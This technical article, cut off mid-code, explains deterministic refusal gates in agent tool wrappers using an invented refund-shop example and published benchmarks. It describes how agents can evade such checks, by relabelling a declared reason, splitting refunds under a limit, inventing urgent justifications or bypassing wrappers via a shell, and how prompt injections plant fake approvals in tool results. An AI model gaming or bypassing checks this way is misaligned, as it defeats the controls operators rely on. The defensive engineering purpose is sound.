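# Hard-coded refusals in tool wrappers: a deterministic backstop for language-model agents, and what happens when the agent retries

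## What a hard-coded refusal in a tool wrapper is

A hard-coded refusal is a fixed rule in ordinary program code that stops an AI agent from taking a particular action, regardless of what the agent's language model outputs. A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order or pay out money, it needs tools, which are functions that a developer has written and described to it. It uses a tool by producing a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and gives values for its arguments. The *harness* is the program that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool calls and returns the results to it. A *tool wrapper* is code around a tool that receives every call before the tool runs. The wrapper contains the *gate*, a deterministic check that allows or refuses the call without using a model.

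A refusal in a tool wrapper is the gate's decision not to run a call, whereas most writing on AI uses the word for a model declining a request. Papers also call the gate's decision a block, a denial or a rejection. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for machinery maintenance, describes this approach, a deterministic policy outside the model, as the dominant defence pattern.

### From the model to the tool and back

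In an invented example, a shop's support agent has a tool called `issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason)`. The shop's policy requires a supervisor's approval for every refund above 200 and every refund with the reason "goodwill". A customer complains that a parcel came two weeks late and asks for 250 back. The model produces a call to `issue_refund` for order 8841, with the amount 250 and the reason "late delivery".

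A payment requested through a tool call isn't made until the harness runs the tool. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the steps. The model's response contains a block with an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. The harness reads the block, runs the named function and sends the outcome back in a new message. That message repeats the identifier to link the result to the request, and it can include an error flag, `is_error`. The model then continues with the result in the conversation.

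The wrapper comes in between reading the block and running the function. For the invented shop it could look like this:

```
function wrapped_issue_refund(call, approvals):
    order, amount, reason = call.arguments

    needs_approval = amount > 200 or reason == "goodwill"
    if needs_approval and not approvals.cover(order, amount, reason):
        return result(call.id, is_error = true,
                      text = "Refund not issued: no supervisor approval on record.")

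    receipt = issue_refund(order, amount, reason)
    return result(call.id, is_error = false, text = receipt)
```

The gate is the line that sets `needs_approval` and the `if` below it. `approvals` stands for a record that supervisors can write to and the agent cannot. For order 8841 the record is empty, so the function returns before it reaches `issue_refund`. The model receives an error result that carries the identifier of its request and one sentence of text. If the record had contained an approval for the 250, the call would have gone through and the model would have received a receipt.

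Published systems also add the refusal to the conversation and let the run continue. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built gates for a simulated airline. A rejection message replaces the tool result, and the agent can then plan again. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) gives the algorithm for a whole turn of its harness. The program decides on each proposed call, adds a message to the model's context for each call it denies, runs the calls it allows, and then calls the model again. It stops when a response contains no tool call or when the loop reaches its limit.

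A model can correct its mistake after a refusal only if it can read the refusal message, and a developer can prevent that by sending the message through the wrong channel. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, the model reads some errors but not others. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes a tool error as a result that the model reads, and a protocol error as a response that the model never sees. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), classes failures of business logic, such as a refund without approval, as tool errors. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a check on a tool in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can either skip the call and return a message or throw an exception that halts the run.

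### Why it is a backstop

The operator of the shop's agent puts the refund policy in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before it deals with a customer. When the model applies the policy correctly, it seeks approval before it calls the tool, and the gate lets the call through. The gate is a backstop because it acts only when the model misapplies the policy. If the operator cut the policy from the prompt, the model would learn of the approval rule only when the gate refused a call, and this would happen again with each new customer. The prompt still cannot replace the gate. Jin and colleagues use prompting to guide the model in their design, but they do not count natural-language instructions as a security boundary.

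Agents need a backstop because *permissive tools* run any well-formed call, even one that the written policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues studied these tools on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which the model has to follow a policy document. A permissive cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if it is non-refundable. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without any tool returning an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have seen no sign of a problem. The agent was also inconsistent. It succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts, but it succeeded five times out of five on only 8% of the tasks.

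The gates refused at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini and in 43 of 250 with gpt-5.2. These counts probably include some harmless calls. Agents built today shouldn't be expected to show the same rates, because both models are well behind current ones and Reddy and colleagues did not replicate the gpt-5.2 arm. Still, the stronger model had a call refused in about one run in six, which suggests that better models don't make the check redundant. The check is redundant when the tool enforces the policy itself. For example, the benchmark's retail tools raise an error on a forbidden cancellation, and gates added little there.

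### What determinism guarantees, and what it leaves open

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a pure function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The check writes nothing and calls no model, so the same call in the same state gets the same verdict every time, however persuasive the customer has been in the meantime. In *Before the Tool Call*, a preprint from the company APort about its own authorisation scheme, Uchibeke (2026) attributes this consistency to the rules, which use comparisons and list-membership tests, with no sampling, loops or calls to outside services.

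State is one of the gate's inputs. If the gate refuses the refund and a supervisor then approves it, the identical call now passes, which is consistent because the state has changed. Uchibeke's sample credential for an agent includes a daily spending cap and a limit on calls per minute. A rule on either one gives repeatable verdicts only if the gate receives the running total as part of the state.

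Some designs check the state that a call would produce instead of the call itself. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does this by building on the reference monitor, a component that stands between a program and everything it tries to access, citing Anderson (1972). When the agent proposes call t in state s, the monitor holds the call, computes the next state, s′ = Δ(s, t), and applies a policy predicate Π to s′. If Π(s′) is Block, the monitor discards s′, leaves the state at s, and gives the agent structured feedback. In the invented shop, two refunds of 150 on the same order both pass the gate above, because neither exceeds 200. A predicate over the resulting state could include the total refunded on the order, and it would block the second refund.

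The gate as written will therefore let split refunds through every time. Enforcing a rule deterministically does not make the rule correct. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents with a formally verified core, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy, and that it can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve the wrong address if a compromised directory returns it. Rules can also refuse calls they should allow. When Reddy and colleagues audited their own gates, all 161 of one gate's refusals were justified, but only 5% of another's were.

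The shop's gate also depends on an argument it cannot check. `reason` is a *declared value*, meaning the model supplies it from its own judgement, so a goodwill payment of 150 labelled "late delivery" passes without approval.

Even a mathematical proof depends on such conditions. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their gate in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that every allowed call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. This guarantees that the agent cannot cause a change the policy denies, as long as the evidence the gate reads matches the real state and every consequential call passes through the gate. The guarantee also depends on the rules that people wrote and reviewed.

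A correct refusal does not by itself solve the customer's problem. On the 26 airline tasks where a gate fired at least once, the gpt-4o-mini agent succeeded in 33.1% of its attempts with gates, compared with 13.8% without them, but about two-thirds of its attempts with gates still failed.

### How a gate differs from other guardrails

"Guardrail" covers a lot of machinery, and the refund of 250 is a convenient way to tell the pieces apart.

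Schema validation would let the unapproved refund of 250 through. A schema lists a tool's arguments and their types, and a validator rejects a call that lacks an amount or has text where a number belongs. Sankar and colleagues point out that a well-formed action is not necessarily permitted, because permission may depend on the state of the backend, earlier actions or a prior authorisation. A developer could write a maximum of 200 into the schema. That would stop the unapproved refund, but also every refund above 200 that a supervisor has approved, because the schema has no access to the approvals.

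Text filters are poorly placed to stop a tool call. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails check the user's message and output guardrails check the final answer, by which time the shop has paid. Input guardrails also run alongside the model by default, so a tool may run before one of them triggers. According to the documentation on Docs.rs for the Rust library *adk_guardrail*, its text checks cannot express "this tool may run, but not with these arguments".

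A second model acting as judge does see the call, and it can apply rules that nobody knows how to write as a comparison. A judge that reads the whole conversation might detect that "late delivery" is a poor description of a goodwill payment, which the gate cannot do. But its verdict comes from another model, and Uchibeke warns that attackers can manipulate a screening model too. Sankar and colleagues, who used a judge to look for breaches that their formal rules did not cover, treat its figures as approximate. The two controls suit different rules, and checking whether 250 is more than 200 does not need a model.

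Operating-system permissions and sandboxes work at a lower level, controlling access to files, processes and network connections. They can control whether the agent's process reaches the payment service at all, but they can't distinguish a refund of 150 from one of 5,000. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this kind of confinement covers execution paths that checks on tool calls may miss.

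Human review is closest to the shop's rule, because a person ultimately decides. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes an approval step in which the run pauses, the application stores its state, and the same run resumes after somebody approves or rejects the action. The shop's gate instead checks for an existing approval and immediately allows or refuses the action. The same guide advises developers who need checks around every custom tool call to put the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which is where a wrapper sits.

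### Older ideas behind the gate

Security engineers had worked out most of the reasoning by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information. The paper offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and three of them apply directly to gates.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it because a mistake that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, so somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line. That is easy for a ten-line gate but may be hard for a policy of several hundred rules.

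*Fail-safe defaults* means basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause wrongful refusals, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in an exclusion rule tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed. The shop's gate violates this principle because it lists the cases that need approval and lets everything else pass. If a new reason, "courtesy", is added, small courtesy payments will need no approval. Anthropic documents a script for its coding agent, Claude Code, that denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories without confirmation. The script would miss `rm -fr`, which does the same thing but does not contain that string. Uchibeke's sample refund policy follows the principle by denying any reason code that is not on a list. An exclusion rule is defensible as a backstop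 against one known mistake because it interferes with so little else, but its author should expect it to miss some cases. The same principle applies to whether a gate that cannot reach a decision should let the call through (fail-open) or refuse it (fail-closed).

*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. Agent toolkits do not always provide it. OpenAI's tool guardrails cover the functions a developer defines, but not hosted tools or some built-in ones, including the shell tool. An agent with a shell and the shop's payment credentials could send the refund request straight to the payment service, bypassing the wrapper around `issue_refund`.

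A closer relative comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a *shield* that keeps the learner safe while it explores. The designer writes a safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time, and supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the specification and model as a game and rules out every action that would let the environment force an unsafe state. The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and correct the chosen action only if it is unsafe, which the paper calls minimum interference. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields once, before training starts, for small grid worlds with lava to avoid.

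A shield can intervene early because it has a model of what follows from each action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The shop's gate has no such model and examines one call at a time.

The other difference is that a shield placed after the learner replaces a bad action with a safe one, whereas a gate refuses it and leaves the next move to the model. Substitution would be awkward for refunds, because cutting a refund from 250 to 200 would satisfy the rule but pay the customer an amount that nobody agreed to. Sankar and colleagues have tried a cautious version, which searches for a nearby call that the policy allows and that preserves the user's intent. It found such a call in 88 of 252 replayed refusals caused by argument values. Their running system does not use the search yet, so the model still has to work out its own correction.

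## Choosing which calls to refuse, and on what evidence

Only part of a written refund policy belongs in a gate. A rule is worth hard-coding if the tool would otherwise run the forbidden call, the gate can check the rule from the call's arguments and the current state, and the rule prevents enough harm to justify the good calls it will also refuse.

### Testing a candidate rule

A developer can easily check whether the tool is permissive by sending it a forbidden call in a test environment. If `issue_refund` already returns an error for a cancelled order, a gate for that case adds little besides code to maintain, as Reddy and colleagues found with the retail tools of τ²-bench. If the tool issues the refund, the rule is still a candidate.

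A gate can implement only one reading of the rule, so someone has to choose that reading before the rule is coded. In *NOMOS*, a paper on compiling written policies into gates, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent without gates on the benchmark's airline tasks. They found that 66.3% of its state-changing calls broke the policy on a strict reading of the clause about customer confirmation, and 36.8% on a more permissive reading.

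The gate also needs the facts on which the rule turns. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, work out what a check loses if it sees only the call. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that came before it, and p the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. A check that sees only A can give it a score between 0 and 1. Measured by squared error, the best such check still has an expected error of

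E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The left-hand term is the uncertainty that remains even when a check has the whole history. The right-hand term is the error added by ignoring the history, and it is zero only if every history that leads to the same call gives the same probability of compliance. Suppose the shop's agent requests 250 for order 8841 in two equally likely conversations, one with a supervisor's approval and one without. Then p is 1 with the approval and 0 without it, so the left-hand term is 0 and the right-hand term is 0.25, which is the error of a check that answers "50%" every time. A check that sees only the call and must answer yes or no will be wrong in one of the two conversations, however good its code is.

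This theorem covers only checks whose sole input is the call. Kang and colleagues use it to argue for a model that reads the conversation, but the shop's gate also reads the approval record, which differs between the two conversations. In their audit of the airline policy, 29 of the 43 requirements depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. That count combines two kinds of evidence. The harness can store an earlier tool result and ordinary code can compare its fields, but code is much worse at working out whether a customer who wrote "fine, whatever" agreed to the refund.

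Some tools accept such broad arguments that a wrapper can't determine from them which calls to refuse. In their paper on *Sapien*, a Google system that restricts an agent's tool calls, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast a payment tool, whose effect is explicit in its arguments, with a tool that runs any Python program. A test on the argument can't establish whether an arbitrary program does what the user wants. A developer who wants to cap refunds should therefore give the agent a refund tool and withhold the one that runs arbitrary programs.

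### Weighing harm against false refusals

The remaining test is arithmetic, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 refund calls in a year and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. A candidate rule refuses 60% of the wrong calls and 0.5% of the 9,800 good ones. It therefore stops 120 wrong refunds, lets 80 through and refuses 49 good ones.

Let w be the share of calls that are wrong, c the share of wrong calls that the rule catches, and f the share of good calls that it refuses. Let L be the loss from a wrong call and K the cost of a false refusal. The rule pays for itself if

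w · c · L > (1 − w) · f · K

With the numbers above, this comes to 120 L > 49 K, so the rule is worthwhile if a wrong refund costs more than about 41% of what a false refusal costs. If a wrong refund loses the shop 250 and a false refusal uses staff time worth 15, the rule saves 30,000 and costs 735.

Whether the rule is worth having depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. If a better model makes only 10 wrong calls in 10,000, the same rule stops 6 of them and still makes about 50 false refusals. To justify the rule, a wrong refund now has to cost more than eight times as much as a false refusal. If a wrong refund costs 250 and a false refusal costs 15, the rule is still worth having, but by a much smaller margin, and nearly nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. A rule that was clearly justified with an old model may need to be reassessed after an upgrade.

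K is easy to underestimate, because it depends on whether the agent has another way to finish the job. Tiffany and colleagues measured this in runs without an attacker, using rules that a model had written. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across office and developer software, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, only 17 of 54 refusals were followed by an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. The refusals there mostly blocked the action that the task existed to perform, such as changing a scheduled payment, and the agent had no other way to do it. A refund is that kind of action, so the shop should assume that a false refusal leaves the customer unpaid until a person steps in.

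### Values that the model declares

A gate can trust some arguments more than others. `order_id` and `amount` determine what the call does. If the model writes 150, the shop pays 150, so a gate that reads the amount is checking what will happen. The same is true of the recipient of a bank transfer. Arguments like `reason`, `urgent` and `user_confirmed` are declared values, which the model states but which don't change what the call does. An author who is unsure which kind an argument is can ask whether changing its value would change how the money moves.

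The shop's gate allows a goodwill refund that is mislabelled, and a refusal can prompt the model to mislabel it. If the gate refuses a refund of 150 labelled "goodwill", the model might change the reason to "damaged" and get the same refund approved. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the customer may have mentioned a dented box and the model can tell from the refusal that the "goodwill" label blocked the refund.

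Agents do invent such reasons. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) checked the tool calls of agents booking business trips under a company manual. The manual allows business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat available, and the agents often made up an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. MENTOR steers agents through procedures like these, and its rule ignores the agent's claim for this reason. It allows business class only if the history of the run establishes both conditions.

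Kang and colleagues found indirect evidence of the same problem on the airline tasks. They measured how often a state-changing call went through even though the agent had skipped a required lookup, such as reading a booking before cancelling it. With ToolGuard, a set of generated Python checks that do not see the conversation, this rate rose from 14.7% to 35.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by about four to five percentage points for two other models. They consider this consistent with agents changing an argument until the check passes, still without doing the lookup. The increase doesn't prove that explanation, but the results show that a call can pass a fixed check when the agent hasn't done the lookup the policy requires.

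The shop can keep `reason` as an argument if the gate looks for evidence behind it:

```
function supported(reason, order):
    if reason == "late delivery":
        return carrier.delivered(order) > carrier.promised(order)
    if reason == "damaged":
        return claims.accepted(order)
    return false

needs_approval = amount > 200 or not supported(reason, order)
```

`carrier` holds the courier's delivery dates, and `claims` holds damage reports that warehouse staff have accepted. Relabelling the goodwill refund as "damaged" now works only if the order has an accepted claim. The new version also closes the gap that "courtesy" opened in the old one, because any label without supporting evidence needs a supervisor.

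### Evidence that the agent cannot write

The general remedy is to take facts from tool results, the user's own messages and approval records, and never from the model's description of them. Yu and colleagues' gate does this by keeping a store of facts that it updates only from fields in real tool results and from the user's turns. If an attacker plants the sentence "the user has approved this transfer" in a document and the agent repeats it, the sentence doesn't enter the store. The gate also accepts each confirmation for only one call, so an agent that retries a failed payment has to ask the user again. Otherwise the agent could end up making a payment very different from the one the user agreed to.

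Each source is good evidence for only some facts. A customer's "yes" shows that the customer agrees, but not that a supervisor does. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against simulated customers who try to talk them into breaking a shop's policy. One customer wants the refund for a speaker sent as a gift card to a new email address. She says that a supervisor approved a credit a couple of weeks ago, that a previous representative confirmed it, and that she is now authorising it verbally. The benchmark's policy allows such a credit only if the account already has an approved entry with the same amount and email address, so a gate that checks for that entry can ignore all three claims.

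The same customer also asks the agent to add a small credit to the shop's approved list and then issue the gift card. If the agent had a tool that could write to the list, it could create the evidence for its own call, so only supervisors can write to it.

Tool results also need some care because they often contain text that strangers wrote. Kang and colleagues altered the results of two lookup tools to include a fake system note of prior approval. Such a note doesn't affect a gate that compares the field `approved_amount` with the refund, but a gate that searches the whole result for the word "approved" would treat the note as approval.

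Whoever writes a rule also has to decide how it treats a missing fact, and often does so by accident through the rule's wording. Yu and colleagues distinguish preconditions, which refuse a call until something is true, from prohibitions, which refuse it while something is true. If the fact is missing, a precondition refuses the call and a prohibition lets it through. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on orders flagged for fraud, but nobody has run the fraud check on order 8841. The order has no flag, so a prohibition lets the refund through. The precondition "refund only orders that the fraud check has cleared" would refuse it. Because preconditions refuse calls when facts are missing, Yu and colleagues' compiler favours them for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

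### Fixed rules and rules written for each task

The shop can write its rules in advance because its agent has one job. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for a general-purpose assistant. Sending money is right if the user asked it to refund the person who paid them last week, but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule on the payment tool must either allow the theft or block the refund. They propose having a model write rules for each task and ordinary code enforce them.

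*Progent* (2025) is an earlier system of this kind. The developer wraps the agent's tools and can add some generic rules, and a model then derives further rules from the user's request. The rules are deterministic conditions on tool names and arguments. As the agent works, a model also judges whether a tool's result calls for changing the rules, and rewrites them if so. The rules can then adapt as details of the task emerge, but the model that rewrites them is exposed to untrusted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result may lead the model to loosen the rules during an update. Yu and colleagues report that a later version of Progent uses a solver to classify each update as narrowing or widening the permissions.

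Where possible, Sapien keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy, which sees only the user's request and the tool documentation. Because this model cannot see the data, it writes rules that refer to results the agent will receive later. For the refund to last week's payer, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the list. The condition is fixed before the agent starts, so a tool result can supply values for it but cannot change it.

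This fails if the user doesn't specify the task, for example by asking the assistant to do whatever is on a web page. Sapien then leaves part of the policy blank and has the model fill it in after the agent has fetched the page. Anyone who can edit the page can in effect write that part of the policy, although Tiffany and colleagues reply that such a person could add malicious tasks to the page anyway.

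They tested the policies by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, then checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would reach the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, where the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, the policies ruled out 65% and the list 32%. In ordinary use on AgentDojo, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy.

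Rules that a model writes in advance can also fail because the model has to guess what the data looks like. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Other policies left out a lookup tool that the agent needed. Writing the rules takes time too. AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average with Sapien, and 12 to 62 seconds without any policy.

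Yu and colleagues compared Progent with their own fixed rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. They tested both defences on the same agent, built on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. Progent also used that model to write its rules.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
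|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules written for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, fixed rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

All 16 attacks that got past Progent involved requests that did not name the recipient's account. Twelve came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, either "like last month" or from a named file, and four came from refund tasks whose recipient was in the transaction history. A rule derived from such a request could not restrict payment to the correct account, so the attacker's account number passed. The fixed rule came from the bank's policy document, which allows payments only to parties that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, and it applied however the user phrased the request.

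Under that rule, the gate refused the real payment as well in the task with the bill in a file, because the legitimate account number also appears only in the file. In 8 of 288 runs, the gate let the agent divert a planted payment to someone already in the account's history, because the policy permits paying such people.

The comparison comes from the developers of one of the two systems, and they could run Progent only with model-written rules because its public code includes no hand-written ones. They say Progent's own paper reports much better results on AgentDojo, with 1.0% attack success and a three-point loss of utility for model-written rules, and 0% attack success for hand-written ones. A stronger model might well write better rules than the 26-billion-parameter one did. The 16 banking tasks are also too few to establish that agents complete more ordinary tasks with the fixed rules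 than with Progent. The evidence about account numbers is more persuasive than the percentages, because no model can derive from a request a fact that the request doesn't contain. Sapien's references to later tool results partly address this problem, but in the bill task the file contains both the attacker's number and the real one.

For an agent with a written policy and a narrow job, fixed rules are the better starting point. They don't have to be generated at run time, and staff can review them before the agent serves any customers. An assistant that takes arbitrary requests probably needs fixed rules for whatever holds across all tasks and task-specific rules for the rest.

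### Rules that need a model or a person

Some rules fail the tests because they depend on what people said or meant. Whether an agent followed "Offer a replacement before a refund" depends on what it said in the conversation. "Use goodwill refunds sparingly with customers who complain often" requires interpretation even when all the facts are known. Hashemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the fixed checks they tested, which they call Tool-Guard after the system they adapted. These checks use the call's arguments, the current database and earlier tool results, so they can miss a violation that is evident only in the dialogue.

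A verifier model can read that dialogue. PolicyGuard sends each state-changing call to a second model, along with the policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far. This verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a short explanation. Kang and colleagues tested it on 50 airline tasks. The share that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. ToolGuard's generated checks raised GPT 5.4 to 52% but cut Sonnet to 58% and Gemini to 44%, because the checks refused too many legitimate changes. On the retail and telecom tasks, the verifier improved results by only about one percentage point.

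The paper's strongest evidence that the conversation matters is a test in which the verifier did not see it. With the same verifier model and policy, the agent failed in all 104 runs that called for a legitimate change, compared with a 26% success rate when the verifier saw the dialogue. Without the dialogue, the verifier could not tell whether the customer had confirmed a booking.

*TACT-Bench* reports the opposite result on false refusals. Hashemi Rad and colleagues adapted both kinds of defence to their simulated shop and ran them with six models. Without a defence, 39.3% of attacks led to a failure, which they define to include not finishing the legitimate part of the request. Tool-Guard and the verifier reduced this to almost the same level, 30.9% and 29.9%. But in conversations with honest customers, Tool-Guard refused 0% to 5.9% of state-changing calls, depending on the agent's model,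 while the verifier blocked 18.4% to 38.3%. Some of those blocks were justified, but honest customers got what they asked for in 85.9% of conversations with the verifier, compared with 92.7% without a defence and 95.6% with Tool-Guard.

The two papers probably disagree because their fixed checks were very different. Kang and colleagues compared their verifier with generated code that refused far too many calls. The checks in *TACT-Bench* could use the database and earlier tool results, and the shop's policy defined many permissions as entries on an account. The domains and customers also differed, so neither result shows which approach is better in general. Together, the results suggest that a shop should first turn as many of its rules as it can into records, then use a verifier for the rest.

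A verifier is also slower and more expensive to run than a gate, which decides in microseconds. Yu and colleagues, who were again testing a rival, built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that it made the average airline conversation take 74% longer, with 347 verifier calls in 250 conversations. When Kang and colleagues replaced GPT 5.4 with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier, each trial cost about 13% less, but the share of tasks solved every time fell from 58% to 52%.

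Customers' false claims can also mislead the verifier, since it reads the same conversation as the agent. When Kang and colleagues had customers falsely claim a supervisor's approval, the agent handled 21 of 24 forbidden requests correctly in all four attempts, down from all 24. That was still better than the 18 without a verifier. The shop has an approval record, though, so a gate can check this particular claim against it regardless of what the customer says.

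The shop can use a gate and a verifier together if the verifier can only add to the gate's refusals. Sapien uses model judgements this way, for example to check whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker who fools the judge gets past that one check, but the fixed conditions on the tool, the recipient and the order of calls still apply. The shop's gate would enforce the limit of 200, and a verifier could check whether the agent had offered a replacement first.

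Other decisions need human judgment. Tiffany and colleagues note that whether a large transfer needs confirmation depends on how reversible it is and how much risk the user will accept, and that neither can be determined from the request alone. Whether to give an angry customer with a weak claim 250 as goodwill is a similar decision. The gate leaves that decision to a supervisor and checks only for the supervisor's approval.

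## Building the check and placing it before the tool

A gate parses and normalises the arguments, reads the current state, evaluates the rules in a fixed order, reaches a verdict, logs it, and then either runs the tool or returns a refusal. The arguments come first because the gate can't look up an order until it has a usable order number. The gate logs the verdict before running the tool so that the record exists even if the tool crashes.

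### How the rules combine

Sankar and colleagues give the verdict as a formula. They write each rule as a permit, which places a call in a class of authorised actions, a requirement, which adds a condition that must also hold, or a prohibition, which rules the call out. With P, R and F for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to a call, the decision is

D(tool, arguments, state) = allow ⇔ (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₖ) ∧ (R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₘ) ∧ (¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ) ∧ E

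The state includes the record of earlier calls, and E is true if every relevant rule evaluated without an error. A call needs only one permit, but it must meet every requirement and no prohibition may apply. If no permit holds, the gate refuses by default. A broad permit can't override an unmet requirement, so a developer can add a requirement without rereading all the permits.

In the invented shop, a permit could allow refunds on the signed-in customer's own orders. A requirement could be a supervisor's approval where the policy calls for it, and a prohibition could block refunds on orders with a fraud flag.

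The order of the rules doesn't affect whether a call passes, because all of them have to hold, but it can affect which reason the agent receives. Reddy and colleagues run their four airline gates in sequence, covering eligibility for cancellation, baggage charges, the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. The first gate to reject a call supplies the reason, so an agent whose call breaks two rules learns of them one at a time. Sankar and colleagues instead return every failed rule. If a check stops at the first failure, the developer should put the most basic rule first. Otherwise the agent might seek a supervisor's approval for a refund on somebody else's order.

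### Reading the arguments

A correct rule can still fail because a value arrives in a form that its author didn't expect.

Letter case is the simplest example. The shop's first gate compared the reason with "goodwill", so "Goodwill" would have passed without approval. The later version checks for evidence behind each label, and it wrongly refuses "Late Delivery" because that doesn't match "late delivery". Converting the label to lower case and trimming stray spaces fixes both problems.

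Numbers cause more trouble because they carry no unit. If the gate's limit is 20,000 cents and the tool takes whole euros, a refund of 15,000 euros passes. Putting the unit in the argument's name helps, and a shop that sells in several currencies needs a limit for each. The format can also vary. If the model sends the amount as the text "250", JavaScript converts it to a number and compares it with 200 as intended, while Python raises an error. In German notation "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty, but most parsers read it as one and a quarter. Python's standard JSON parser also accepts NaN ("not a number"), and because `NaN > 200` is false, the check lets it through. A negative amount passes as well and would lower any running total. The gate should accept only an exact, finite decimal above zero and refuse everything else rather than guess what was meant.

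A single string argument can contain several values. The documentation for toolwall, an alpha-stage open-source library that checks tool calls, warns against testing an email recipient by how the string ends. For example, "eve@evil.example, ops@ourco.com" ends with the company's domain, but the message goes to both addresses. toolwall provides a separate email-domain check for this. A developer who controls the tool could also make it take a list of recipients, so the gate could test each one.

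Official code samples written for teaching have similar gaps, and developers copy them. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide to its agent-building toolkit, explains hooks, which are functions the toolkit runs at set points, such as just before a tool call. One sample hook blocks writes to a system directory by testing whether the path starts with "/etc". It would miss `/tmp/../etc/hosts`, which leads to that directory, and refuse `/etc-backup/notes`, which doesn't. A sample from OpenAI refuses any text that contains "sk-", the opening characters of its secret keys, so it also refuses "risk-free".

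Missing fields are harder to notice. Another of Anthropic's hooks protects `.env` files, which often hold passwords. If a call has no `file_path`, the hook substitutes an empty string, which isn't ".env", and allows the call. This does no harm as long as the tool rejects calls without a path. But if a later version of the tool renamed the argument, every call would lack `file_path`, and the hook would allow them all without an error. The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* checks only string arguments, so it would skip a numeric amount. An empty value can also broaden what a call does. In toolwall's example, `delete_records(filter={})` is valid JSON and deletes the whole table.

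After the check, the tool should receive the values the gate parsed. If the gate reads "1.250" as 1.25 and the payment service reads the original string as 1,250, the shop pays a different refund from the one the gate approved. Anthropic's toolkit lets a hook return rewritten arguments for this purpose. But its hooks run in parallel, so a hook that applies a rule can't rely on another hook to clean up the values first.

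### Limiting the total

The shop's gate still lets split refunds through, so an agent that needs approval to refund 350 can refund 200 and then 150 without approval. The agent may do this after a refusal simply because smaller refunds have worked before, not to evade the rule.

The remedy is to compare the limit with what the order's refunds would add up to after the call. If a₁, …, aₙ are the refunds already made on the order and a is the proposed one, the call needs approval when a₁ + … + aₙ + a > 200. In the rewritten gate, the `read_` functions raise an error on any value that they can't interpret:

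```
function decide(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "issue_refund":
        return refuse("no rule permits this tool")

    order_id = read_order_id(args.order_id)
    amount   = read_amount(args.amount)        # exact decimal above zero
    reason   = read_label(args.reason)         # lower case, trimmed

    order = state.order(order_id)
    total = state.refunded(order_id) + amount

    if order.customer != state.customer:
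        return refuse("order belongs to another customer")
    if order.fraud_flag:                       # error if nobody ran the check
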